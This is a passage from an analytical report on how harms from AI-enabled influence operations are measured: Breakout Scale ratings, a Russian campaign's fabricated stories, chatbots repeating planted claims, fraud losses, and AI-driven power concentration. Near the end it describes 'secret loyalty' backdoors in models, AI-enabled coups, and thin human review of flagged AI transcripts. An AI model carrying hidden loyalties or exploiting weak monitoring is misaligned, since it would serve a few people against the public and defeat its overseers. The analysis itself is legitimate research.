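| Output: what the operators publish | A list of their accounts and websites | Nobody may read it |
| Reach: how many people could have seen it | View or follower counts from each platform | Many of those people scroll past, and totals from several platforms count some of them twice |
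| Engagement: likes, shares and replies | Public reactions to each post | Fake accounts can supply the reactions, while silent readers leave no trace |
| Spread across communities and platforms | Traces of the same story in different places, including the news | A wide audience may reject the story |
| Share of conversation | Counts of posts on a subject before and after the story appears | The count includes jokes and debunking |
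| Belief change | Repeated surveys of the same people, plus a record of what each one saw | People who see propaganda often differ from those who don't, and other events also change opinions |
| Behaviour, such as voting or protesting | Records of what people did, linked to what they saw | Every vote or protest has many other causes |

### Posts, views and likes

The Internet Research Agency posted more than 9 million tweets between 2014 and 2017, but more of them were in Russian than in English, so the total is a poor guide to its effect on Americans. Generative AI makes output an even weaker measure because it lowers the cost of each article. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked site that adopted AI tools and found that it then published more articles, which were no less persuasive than before. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion,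 and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

Reach figures can overstate exposure in some ways and understate it in others. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen content from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) between January 2015 and August 2017. That figure includes people who may have scrolled past a single post, but excludes people who saw the IRA's content only on Twitter, Instagram or YouTube.

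Engagement at least requires a reaction, but the reaction may come from the operators themselves. A pro-Chinese network called Spamouflage Dragon ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Investigators found that only other accounts in the network had responded to its posts.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, designed his scale to avoid these raw totals. An analyst first finds where the operators planted a story, then looks for "breakouts", moments when people outside the operation carry it to a new audience. The analyst assigns a higher category to stories that have spread further.

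| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The story stays in one community on one platform | Iran's attempt to influence Scotland's 2014 independence referendum through Facebook |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out on any | Spamouflage Dragon |
| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms but not into mainstream media | The QAnon conspiracy theory before journalists covered it |
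| 4 | Mainstream media report it | A story from a fake Iranian website about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A politician or other celebrity repeats it | The musician Roger Waters falsely calling the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack and leak of Democratic National Committee emails, after which the committee's chair resigned |

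Analysts can apply the scale to public evidence while an operation is still running, and a rating can fall as well as rise. Nimmo intended it partly to help investigators decide where to put their resources, so it is a working example of a priority scale for persuasion that doesn't depend on death counts or dollar losses.

The categories rank potential impact, though, and Nimmo states that actual impact may differ. The Houston rallies count as Category 6 because the invitation mentioned firearms, even though almost nobody came. Hostile coverage can also raise a rating, since a newspaper that condemns a fake account still introduces it to new readers. The steps between categories have no fixed size, so an analyst can't average the ratings or use them to calculate expected harm.

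A more serious problem is that some operations don't try to spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* describes the scale as suitable for campaigns that seek to go viral but limited for those that don't depend on wide exposure. Private conversations with a chatbot, like those in the persuasion experiments, could change thousands of minds and still stay in Category 1 because nobody else would see them.

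### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub measured share of conversation, the next step in the table. They studied Storm-1516, a campaign that DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes as publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence. Two of the researchers, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, explained their *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) paper in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

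Storm-1516 uses a method called narrative laundering. Its operators invent a story and post it online, then use influencers to spread it to communities inclined to believe it. If that succeeds, ordinary users repeat the story without knowing where it came from.

The researchers followed 11 such stories over about a year and a half. All accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of corruption through extravagant purchases, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery for his wife. These details made the stories traceable. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and "Cartier" together before the jewellery story, and it is hard to discuss that story without using the word.

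For each story, the researchers counted the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy and those that also contained a keyword for the story, starting several weeks before it appeared. This let them measure the story's share of posts mentioning Zelenskyy without collecting millions of posts. They read a large sample to check that the keyword identified the right posts. Before the story about a yacht appeared, its share was close to zero. Across all 11 stories, posts about the fabrication made up about 8 per cent of posts mentioning Zelenskyy in the following week.

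It is hard to think of another cause for a sudden burst of posts about Zelenskyy and Cartier, so the link to the campaign is unusually firm. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Suppose people posted about Zelenskyy a million times in a week and 80,000 of those posts concerned the yacht. The share is 8 per cent whether those 80,000 replaced posts about the war or were added to what people would have posted anyway. It also includes posts mocking the story. The researchers chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than Storm-1516's other inventions.

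### Changing the subject without changing minds

Linvill argues that getting people to talk about a subject can be as powerful as persuading them, partly because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. For example, someone who spends an evening arguing that Zelenskyy doesn't own a yacht hasn't changed their mind about him, but they have spent that time on a subject Russian operatives chose. The argument is plausible, but the keyword counts measure only what people talk about. Showing an effect on policymakers would take evidence that a politician noticed the stories and acted differently.

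In the best-known study of belief change, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 election campaign and linked their answers to posts in their feeds from Russia's Internet Research Agency. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom probably needed no persuading to vote for Donald Trump. Users also saw far more political content from American politicians and news media than from Russia.

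These results are compatible, and the different platforms and periods (Twitter in 2016, X in 2023 to 2025) explain only part of the difference. Eady and colleagues compared people who saw more Russian posts with people who saw fewer. That design can detect a sizeable change in the opinions of the people exposed, but it would struggle to detect a small one and can't detect an effect that reached both groups, such as a shift in the news agenda for everyone. As a rough guide, a simple comparison between two groups of 750 people has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Repeated surveys of the same people narrow that margin, but close elections are decided by much smaller margins.

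The Clemson design, by contrast, can detect a change in what a whole platform discusses but cannot show whether anyone's opinion changed. It also depends on distinctive words. If a campaign encouraged people to call Zelenskyy "corrupt" without mentioning the yacht, the design could not distinguish the resulting posts from those that already called him that.

### What AI added to two operations

OpenAI has used the Breakout Scale since it began reporting on influence operations that use its models. None of the operations in its first such report, in 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered campaigns by accounts that probably originated in China. CyberScoop reports that these campaigns scored 1 and 2, with little sign that anyone outside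 their own networks noticed them. It adds that OpenAI is not neutral, because it needs data centres and the accounts had joined the American debate over building them.

The ratings were higher in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The company gave its first Category 5 rating to a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. In one internal report, the operators claimed to have posed as the local education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose legacy Ukrainians and Poles dispute. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and Bot Mutiny's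 *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against taking their claims of impact at face value.

The second operation, from Iran, invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that figure measures potential reach, not readership. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. It rated batches of social media comments by the same operators, which attracted few likes or replies, Category 2. The higher rating depends on what counts as mainstream media. Bot Mutiny notes that the outlets included the community section of the website Daily Kos, whose staff don't review posts before publication, so an article there is similar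 to a social media post.

These ratings describe whole operations, and AI may have contributed little to either result. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, but also used it for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. Much of the think tank's published work was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before generative AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. If the Russian operation would have reached Category 5 without ChatGPT, the uplift on this scale was zero, even if ChatGPT saved the operators many hours.

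The rise from 2 to 5 also does not establish a trend, because OpenAI sees only the operations that use its models and that its investigators catch. Among the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This suggests that access to editors matters more than the volume of text, which AI makes easier to increase.

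### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

AI can also spread a false story that someone else planted. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

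The cause was probably a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for a new accusation may find only pages from the people making it. It isn't clear that the Russian operators were targeting chatbots.

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda vary widely. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of the 128 answers each model gave. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes a larger automated audit, also published in PNAS, in which leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier research had suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's version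 of events, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to studies that put a few questions to a few models, a criticism that also applies to GDI's sample of two models.

Much of the gap could come from the choice of questions, because GDI deliberately looked for data voids. Suppose a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70 per cent of answers about data voids and 2 per cent of other answers. If one question in 100 is about a data void, the overall rate is 2.7 per cent. The overall rate is a better guide to ordinary use, but the rate for data voids matters more in the first hours after a story breaks, when Storm-1516 would want chatbots to repeat its stories.

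A claim that a chatbot repeats can do harm only if someone asks the question and believes the answer. The Talarico test showed how the tools would answer but did not measure how many Texans asked. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an audit by Greene in which most answers about how, when and where to vote were accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish.

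### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI openly as well. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90 per cent of the adverts. Talarico was among the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations), but still won. Javaid reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

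The election results make a large, decisive effect unlikely, at least in Texas, but they can't rule out a small one. If deepfakes took one percentage point from Talarico, he would have won by slightly less, and nobody could detect that from the result. Republican losses across the country are even weaker evidence, because voters had many other reasons for their choices. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to show similar groups of voters either an AI-made advert or a conventional one with the same message. Spending figures can't substitute for that comparison, because they measure only what the campaigns put in.

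### Simulated campaigns

Researchers can simulate influence operations when data on real ones are missing. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social network in which language models play both ordinary users and covert operators. The main runs had 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 operators. The operators planned a campaign, published posts and adjusted their approach as it went on. Each ordinary user had a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions.

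The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and matched every run with one that had the same civilians but no operators. They then calculated what they call directional lift:

lift = change towards the campaign's goal with operators − change without them

Trust in public institutions fell by 0.336 points more with operators than without. A separate campaign with two goals raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132, although by the end 2.9 per cent of civilians' posts mentioned Russia and only 1.0 per cent mentioned eating insects. Even in a simulation, the amount of talk about a topic can be a poor guide to how much beliefs change.

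The 0.336 figure comes from a simulation and, as Olejnik and colleagues state, doesn't estimate real-world persuasion. When a simulated civilian sees a post, another model judges how persuasive it is, and a formula multiplies that judgement by the civilian's trust in the source, an update rate and several other factors. The researchers set the update rate in advance, and doubling it would roughly double the movement without any change in the campaign. Their statistical tests show only that simulated runs with operators differ reliably from runs without them. The setting also favoured the operators, since there was one for every ten civilians and about half of the civilians came into contact with them.

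The simulation is more useful for following a campaign from plan to effect, which researchers can almost never do on a real platform. They can change one assumption, such as how the feed chooses posts, and see how exposure changes. They could also check whether a survey or a keyword count would have detected a shift in attitudes, because they know exactly how far each simulated attitude moved.

### What a small measured effect could mean

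One reading of this evidence is that influence operations do little harm and that testing effort should go elsewhere. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful change in attitudes, and eight weeks of covert persuasion by an AI assistant moved support for a basic income by about one percentage point. Many operations attract almost no genuine audience. The people who run them have reasons to exaggerate their success to their superiors, and the people who expose them have reasons to exaggerate it too, though they do so less deliberately. *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat* warns that officials who overstate the power of foreign propaganda help the regimes behind it and spread the corrosive idea that outsiders control American politics.

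Alternatively, researchers may be using the wrong methods. They can only measure operations that someone has discovered, which may be the clumsier ones. Surveys of individuals miss effects that pass through journalists and politicians. Measurement may also be getting harder, since platforms restrict access to their data and, as Jackson remarks in the Clemson interview, the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor these campaigns.

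For direct persuasion by fake accounts, the first reading has better support, because researchers have looked for large changes in attitude with methods that should have detected them, and haven't found them. Indirect effects are still an open question. The Storm-1516 study is a good reason for caution, since researchers used a new measure and found a substantial effect that surveys of belief would have missed. The researchers named the effect they expected and worked out how to count it. Unless people who believe that propaganda does hidden damage do the same, no result could count against their claim.

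Slow damage is the hardest to measure. Suppose a campaign lowers trust in elections by half a percentage point a year. A yearly survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it would show no clear change from one year to the next. After ten years the five-point fall would be visible, but researchers would have to separate the campaign's effect from the effects of a decade of scandals, recessions and disputed elections.

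## Turning persuasion into votes, deaths or dollars

Persuasion experiments measure effects in percentage points, but no law or company policy sets a cutoff in those units. To compare persuasion with a pandemic or a ransomware attack, an analyst has to estimate how many people would hear a message, how many would act on it, what their actions would cause and how bad that would be. The last step is harder for elections than for health misinformation, which can kill people, or fraud, which takes their money.

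### From a conversation to votes

Suppose a campaign uses a model to offer 10 million people a political conversation, and 5 per cent complete it. The conversation leads 3 in every 100 of those people to change their vote, and half of the effect lasts until polling day:

10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 7,500 votes

The completion rate is a guess, because participants in the experiments that supply the effect size were paid. The effect size is also uncertain, because researchers often report an average shift on a 100-point scale, and a voter who moves from 20 to 23 will probably not change their vote. The total is about 330 votes if 1 per cent complete the conversation, the effect is 1 point and a third of it lasts. It is 50,000 if 10 per cent complete the conversation, the effect is 10 points and half of it lasts.

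The 7,500 votes are also a gross figure. If the campaign could have moved the same people by 1 point with ordinary adverts, the uplift from AI would be 5,000 votes. An opponent who used a similar model could cancel some or all of that uplift.

Whether 7,500 votes matter depends on the contest. A new voter changes the margin by one, while a voter who switches between the two leading candidates changes it by two.

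| Contest | Margin in votes | Could 7,500 new voters overturn it? | Could 7,500 switched votes overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, US presidential election, 2000 | 537 | Yes | Yes |
| Second place in the first round of Romania's presidential election, 2024 | 2,740 | Yes | Yes |
| Michigan, US presidential election, 2016 | 10,704 | No | Yes |
| Georgia, US presidential election, 2020 | 11,779 | No | Yes |
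| US national popular vote, 2024 | About 2.3 million | No | No |

The votes would also have to be in a state where they could change the result. Michigan has about 3 per cent of the American population, so if the campaign spread its 10 million offers evenly across the country, it would change only about 225 votes there. A campaign that knew in advance which state would be close could do much better by concentrating its offers there.

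### What a changed vote is worth

Even if the 7,500 votes change who wins, they have no agreed value in lives or money. One economist might calculate that the winner's policies will cost the country $10 billion more than the loser's would have, and another that they will save $10 billion. To use either figure in a risk assessment, an analyst must first decide which side should have won, and AI developers and regulators have good reasons not to do that.

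Measuring harm by the outcome also means that a failed deception counts as zero harm, even if a campaign lies to half a million people before its candidate loses.

Alternatively, analysts can treat the deception of each voter as the loss, whoever wins. They then have to choose whom to count. In the example, 500,000 people had the conversation, 15,000 changed their minds and 7,500 still voted differently on polling day. Google DeepMind's researchers think that even a failed attempt at manipulation does some harm, which would favour counting all 500,000. But if the model used only fair and accurate arguments, it deceived nobody and the count should be zero.

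These two views can rank campaigns in opposite orders. On the first view, an honest campaign that elects a disastrous government does great harm and a dishonest campaign that fails does none, while the second view reverses this. The second is more practical for evaluators, because they can look for deception without taking sides in the election, but it still doesn't produce a dollar figure. Dividing a campaign's spending by the votes it gained shows what a vote was worth to the campaign, not what the voter or the country lost, which is a reason to score democratic harm separately instead of converting it to dollars.

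### Deaths from health misinformation

Beliefs about vaccines are easier to link to deaths, because epidemiologists can estimate how much refusing a vaccine raises a person's risk. The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) contains one of the most detailed attempts to make this link. An expert panel simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in Canada week by week from March to November 2021, and matched the simulation to the recorded vaccinations, cases and deaths.

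In the simulation, about 85 per cent of people were willing to be vaccinated, and the rest were split equally between reluctant people and refusers. A survey had found that 34 per cent of reluctant people and 73 per cent of refusers thought COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. The panel ran the simulation again as if everyone with that belief had accepted the vaccine when it became available. It did the same for people who believed that vaccines cause many problems that are being covered up, and finally for everyone who was hesitant.

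| Change to the simulation | Additional people vaccinated | Deaths avoided | Hospital costs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought COVID-19 a hoax or exaggerated accept the vaccine | 2.35 million | 2,800 | C$299 million |
| People who believed in a cover-up of vaccine harms accept it | 3.23 million | 2,900 | C$372 million |
| Everyone accepts it | 4.33 million | 3,000 | C$387 million |

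The 2,800 deaths are 35 per cent of those in the baseline simulation and 56 times the casualty threshold in the state laws. The hospital costs are about US$240 million, less than a quarter of the monetary threshold, and they are not property damage anyway. At the $20 million per casualty that the state laws imply, the deaths alone would be valued at $56 billion. The apparent size of the harm therefore depends heavily on the choice of unit, even within a single estimate.

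The panel assumed that the belief caused the refusal. It had some evidence for this, including an experiment in Britain and the United States in which five images of vaccine misinformation lowered people's intention to be vaccinated by about 6 per cent. But some people may have refused because they distrusted the government, and then agreed with a survey statement that justified their choice. Removing the belief would not have changed their decision. "Exaggerated" also covers a wide range of opinions, some much less extreme than calling the pandemic a hoax.

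Even if the estimate is far too high, the true number of deaths could still be large. If deaths avoided are proportional to the number of people who change their minds, 56 deaths would have been prevented if only one believer in 50 had accepted the vaccine. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The simulation did not change the infection rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people between scenarios, so it left out the protection that additional vaccinations would have given others.

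The Canadian calculation estimates the effect of removing a belief, whatever its source. A 2024 *Science* study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand instead estimates the effect of removing exposure to particular content, which is closer to something a platform or an AI developer could control.

According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the researchers first measured persuasion by showing 8,603 Americans either a neutral post or one of 40 false claims about vaccines. They found that a single false claim lowered the intention to be vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. In a second experiment, 10,122 people saw headlines from 90 widely shared articles. The more a headline implied that the vaccine was harmful, the more it lowered intentions, whether or not the headline was false.

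They then used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, weighting each link by its views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the total. CIDRAP's *Study* reports that these links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 points per American Facebook user, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged content that cast doubt on vaccines. One accurate *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

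The researchers estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen this content. A fall of 2.3 points among 233 million users is equivalent to about 5.4 million people losing the intention to be vaccinated, so the estimate implies that a little over half of them went unvaccinated as a result. It also relies on survey answers given immediately after reading a headline, and assumes that the effects of repeated exposure add up without fading. However, the data covered only links, so the estimate leaves out any effect of videos, photos or written posts.

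Allen told MIT Sloan that the number of preventable deaths "also turns out to be relatively large", but did not give a figure. In the Canadian simulation, vaccinating 1,000 more people prevented about 1.2 deaths. At that rate, vaccinating 3 million more Americans would have prevented about 3,600 deaths, of which the flagged misinformation would account for fewer than 80. This estimate is rough because the two countries had different populations, vaccine supplies and waves of infection.

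A developer who wanted to prevent deaths from persuasion would therefore have to consider more than false claims. A model that sent worried people accurate stories about rare deaths after vaccination could do more damage than one that invented stories about microchips. Both studies describe the size of the possible harm, but neither measured how much AI contributes to it.

These deaths would also fail the single-incident condition, because they followed from millions of separate decisions over many months. Samoa's 2019 measles outbreak, which killed 83 people in a country of 200,000, comes closer to meeting that condition. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* describes how measles vaccination there fell to 31 per cent after a campaign against it on Facebook. A court might treat the outbreak as one incident, but it would be hard to blame the campaign for all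 of it. Two children had died in 2018 when nurses mixed their vaccine with the wrong liquid, so parents already had a real reason to be afraid.

### Dollars from fraud

Fraud is persuasion that ends in a payment, so the victim's bank statement records at least part of the harm. The FBI gave a separate figure for AI-related scams for the first time in its report on 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That report, the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), lists 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, an average of about $40,000 per complaint. This is about 4 per cent of all losses reported to the bureau's internet crime centre that year.

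Investment scams made up $632 million of the total. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of individual conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or company bosses appear to endorse an investment. Scammers who impersonated executives or suppliers in emails and calls cost businesses another $30 million, and romance scams cost victims $19 million.

The true total is probably higher, because many victims don't report fraud or don't realise the scammer used AI. But the figure covers every complaint that mentioned AI, including those where the scam would have worked without it. If scammers would have stolen three-quarters of the money anyway, AI added about $223 million to the losses. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-enabled scams are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited.

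Even so, the evidence on fraud is much better than the evidence on political persuasion, mainly because fraud losses are counted in dollars. Suppose a chatbot spends a week gaining a retired man's trust. If it then talks him into putting $40,000 into a fake investment, the FBI can record that loss. If it instead tells him the wrong election date and he misses his chance to vote, the recorded loss is zero. A test of the model's ability to gain trust would measure much the same skill in both cases.

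Dollars can be a poor measure of harm even when victims lose money. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, sometimes after posing as a romantic interest to obtain them. People under 20 filed 11,316 sextortion complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported losing an average of $115, while people aged 60 and over reported losing an average of $2,433. Measuring harm in dollars would make the harm to an older victim appear 21 times as great, mostly because older people have more money to lose.

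Reported AI-related losses came to $893 million in one year, close to the $1 billion threshold, and a modest allowance for unreported cases would push the total above it. But that total comes from thousands of separate scams. At the average loss, a single incident would need about 25,000 victims to reach $1 billion. One automated operation with a single fake investment platform could conceivably defraud that many people, and might then qualify under the state laws as theft by false pretence, but ordinary scams that people run with help from AI would not.

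### The $78 billion figure

Some researchers have tried to put a price on disinformation as a whole. The best-known estimate, $78 billion a year worldwide, comes from Cavazos (2019), in *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet*. CHEQ, a company that sells protection for online advertising, commissioned the work. The total adds up very different things:

| Component | Amount | What the figure represents |
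|---|---|---|
| Stock markets | $39 billion | An assumed 0.05 per cent of the value of the world's shares |
| Financial misinformation | $17 billion | Losses of American retirement savers to misleading advice |
| Reputation management | $9.54 billion | The forecast size of the whole market for managing and analysing social media |
| Public health | $9 billion | The American cost of vaccine-preventable disease in adults |
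| Platform safety | $3 billion | Apparently a minimum for Facebook's spending on safety |
| Politics | $400 million | An assumed 2 per cent of election spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | $250 million | Roughly the advertising income of extremist and disinformation websites |

Half of the $78 billion comes from falls in share prices. Cavazos's main example is a false ABC News report in December 2017 that Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser, would testify against Donald Trump. American shares lost $341 billion within half an hour, but the loss had shrunk to $51 billion by the end of the day. MediaPost's *Do Not Conflate Mistakes With Fake News* objects that the report was a journalist's mistake. Falling share prices are also a bad measure of harm to society, since anyone who bought during the dip gained what the sellers lost. The state laws exclude falls in the value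 of equity, so this half would not count towards their monetary threshold.

Politics makes up only 0.5 per cent of the total, and that part measures campaign spending rather than harm. Cavazos assumed that 2 per cent of campaign spending promotes fake news, which gives $200 million for the United States and $140 million for India. If AI halved the cost of producing propaganda, campaigns could publish the same amount for half the money, and the estimate would fall. Cavazos acknowledges that the figure leaves out indirect costs such as loss of faith in institutions.

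A newer estimate has similar problems. The consulting group Sopra Steria put the cost of disinformation in 2024 at $417 billion, according to BriefGlance's *Disinformation's Staggering $417 Billion Toll on the Global Economy* (2026). Of this, $227 billion comes from consumer spending influenced by fake online reviews. If that is the total people spent, it overstates their loss, because they received something for their money. The estimate also includes about $16 billion that social media platforms earned from fraudulent content, according to VOVWORLD's *Fake news costs global economy 417 billion USD annually*. That money is income for the platforms, and some of it may be scam proceeds that the total already includes. The two estimates cover different things, so they don't show that disinformation became five times as costly.

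### The price of rerunning an election

Romania's 2024 presidential election seems to offer a more direct way to put a dollar figure on political manipulation. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, won the first round in November. Intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign to promote him on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the second round, and Romanians voted again in May 2025.

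If the rerun cost €10 for each of Romania's roughly 18 million registered voters, the bill would be €180 million, or about $200 million, a fifth of the state laws' monetary threshold. But this would be the cost of the court's remedy rather than of the manipulation. If the court had let the result stand, the cost would have been zero, even if the campaign had put Georgescu in office. An operation that succeeded without being discovered would therefore count as harmless.

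Rerunning the election would also cost the same whether the TikTok campaign won Georgescu a thousand votes or a million. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place, and nobody has established how many of his votes the campaign caused. The printing and staffing budget doesn't measure what the more than 9 million people who voted in the annulled round may feel they lost. Some of them will think the manipulation robbed them of a fair election, and others will think the court did.

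### Which kinds of persuasion could qualify

Leaving aside the state laws' list of routes, which excludes most persuasion anyway, the main kinds compare with the two thresholds as follows:

| Kind of persuasion | Could the harm be large enough? | Would it be a single incident? |
|---|---|---|
| False advice in a flood or fire, or incitement to a riot | Yes, in deaths and injuries | Yes |
| Health misinformation | Yes, in deaths | Usually not, though a local outbreak might be |
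| Scams | Yes, in dollars over a year or so | Only if one operation took most of the money |
| A hoax that moves financial markets | Not under the state laws | Yes |
| Deceiving voters | No agreed value in either unit | Doubtful, because the persuasion happens over months |
| Slowly reducing trust in institutions | No agreed value in either unit | No |

If legislators replaced the single-incident condition with a yearly total, health misinformation could pass the casualty threshold and AI-enabled fraud could pass the monetary one. Because the law measures harm in casualties and dollars, deceiving any number of voters would still pass neither threshold unless it also led to violence or large financial losses.

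## Concentration of power as a harm without a count

Voters deceived by a campaign can remove the winner at the next election, unless the winner has by then taken control of the courts, the army or the election itself. People have then lost the means to correct the mistake, and thresholds based on deaths or dollar losses do not measure that loss.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case by three conditions, none of which includes a number. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

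### Ruling with fewer people

Even dictators have needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They identified three ways this could happen:

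- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A government automates much of its army or administration with systems built to obey the head of state, even when the orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone with access to a model's training makes it serve a particular person or group while it appears to work normally. If the military then adopts the model, that person has agents inside it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control models far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons development, hacking or persuasion. Contests of persuasion could then be decided by who has the strongest AI, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn.

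The second route could make the others worse, because a secretly loyal model that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds slower routes. Owners of AI could become rich enough to bypass governments, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to serve its citizens. The profile also gives the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as an example of how many people large projects have needed.

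AI companies are already handing over to AI some of the work that lets employees see what their employer is doing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Senior staff still set the overall direction and decide what to release. Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI systems escaping human control, but the same change would also leave fewer employees to notice or resist an executive who misused those systems.

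### A coup that meets no threshold

Myanmar's army took power on 1 February 2021 by detaining Aung San Suu Kyi and other elected politicians before the new parliament could meet. There were no reported deaths that day and no significant property damage. By early 2025, the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a monitoring group, had counted more than 6,000 people killed by the army and its allies. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18 per cent in the year to September 2021, a loss of about $14 billion in an economy of $80 billion.

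Both figures are far above the state laws' thresholds. But the deaths came from thousands of separate shootings, air strikes and arrests, and most of the economic loss was output that people never produced, not destroyed property. If a model had helped plan the takeover, a court would have to decide whether four years of repression and war were one incident, and an evaluator working before the takeover would have had to predict that repression and war.

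Power could also change hands without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue, people vote for whoever offers the best handouts, and most are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes. The usual economic statistics would improve in that scenario, and the harm would have no clear start date from which to count it.

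### Scoring democracy

The obvious substitute for a count is a measure of democracy. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts about elections, courts, the press and civil liberties in almost every country. It combines their answers into indices, including a liberal democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. Hungary's score fell from about 0.69 in 2010 to 0.37 in 2020, according to V-Dem's 2021 report.

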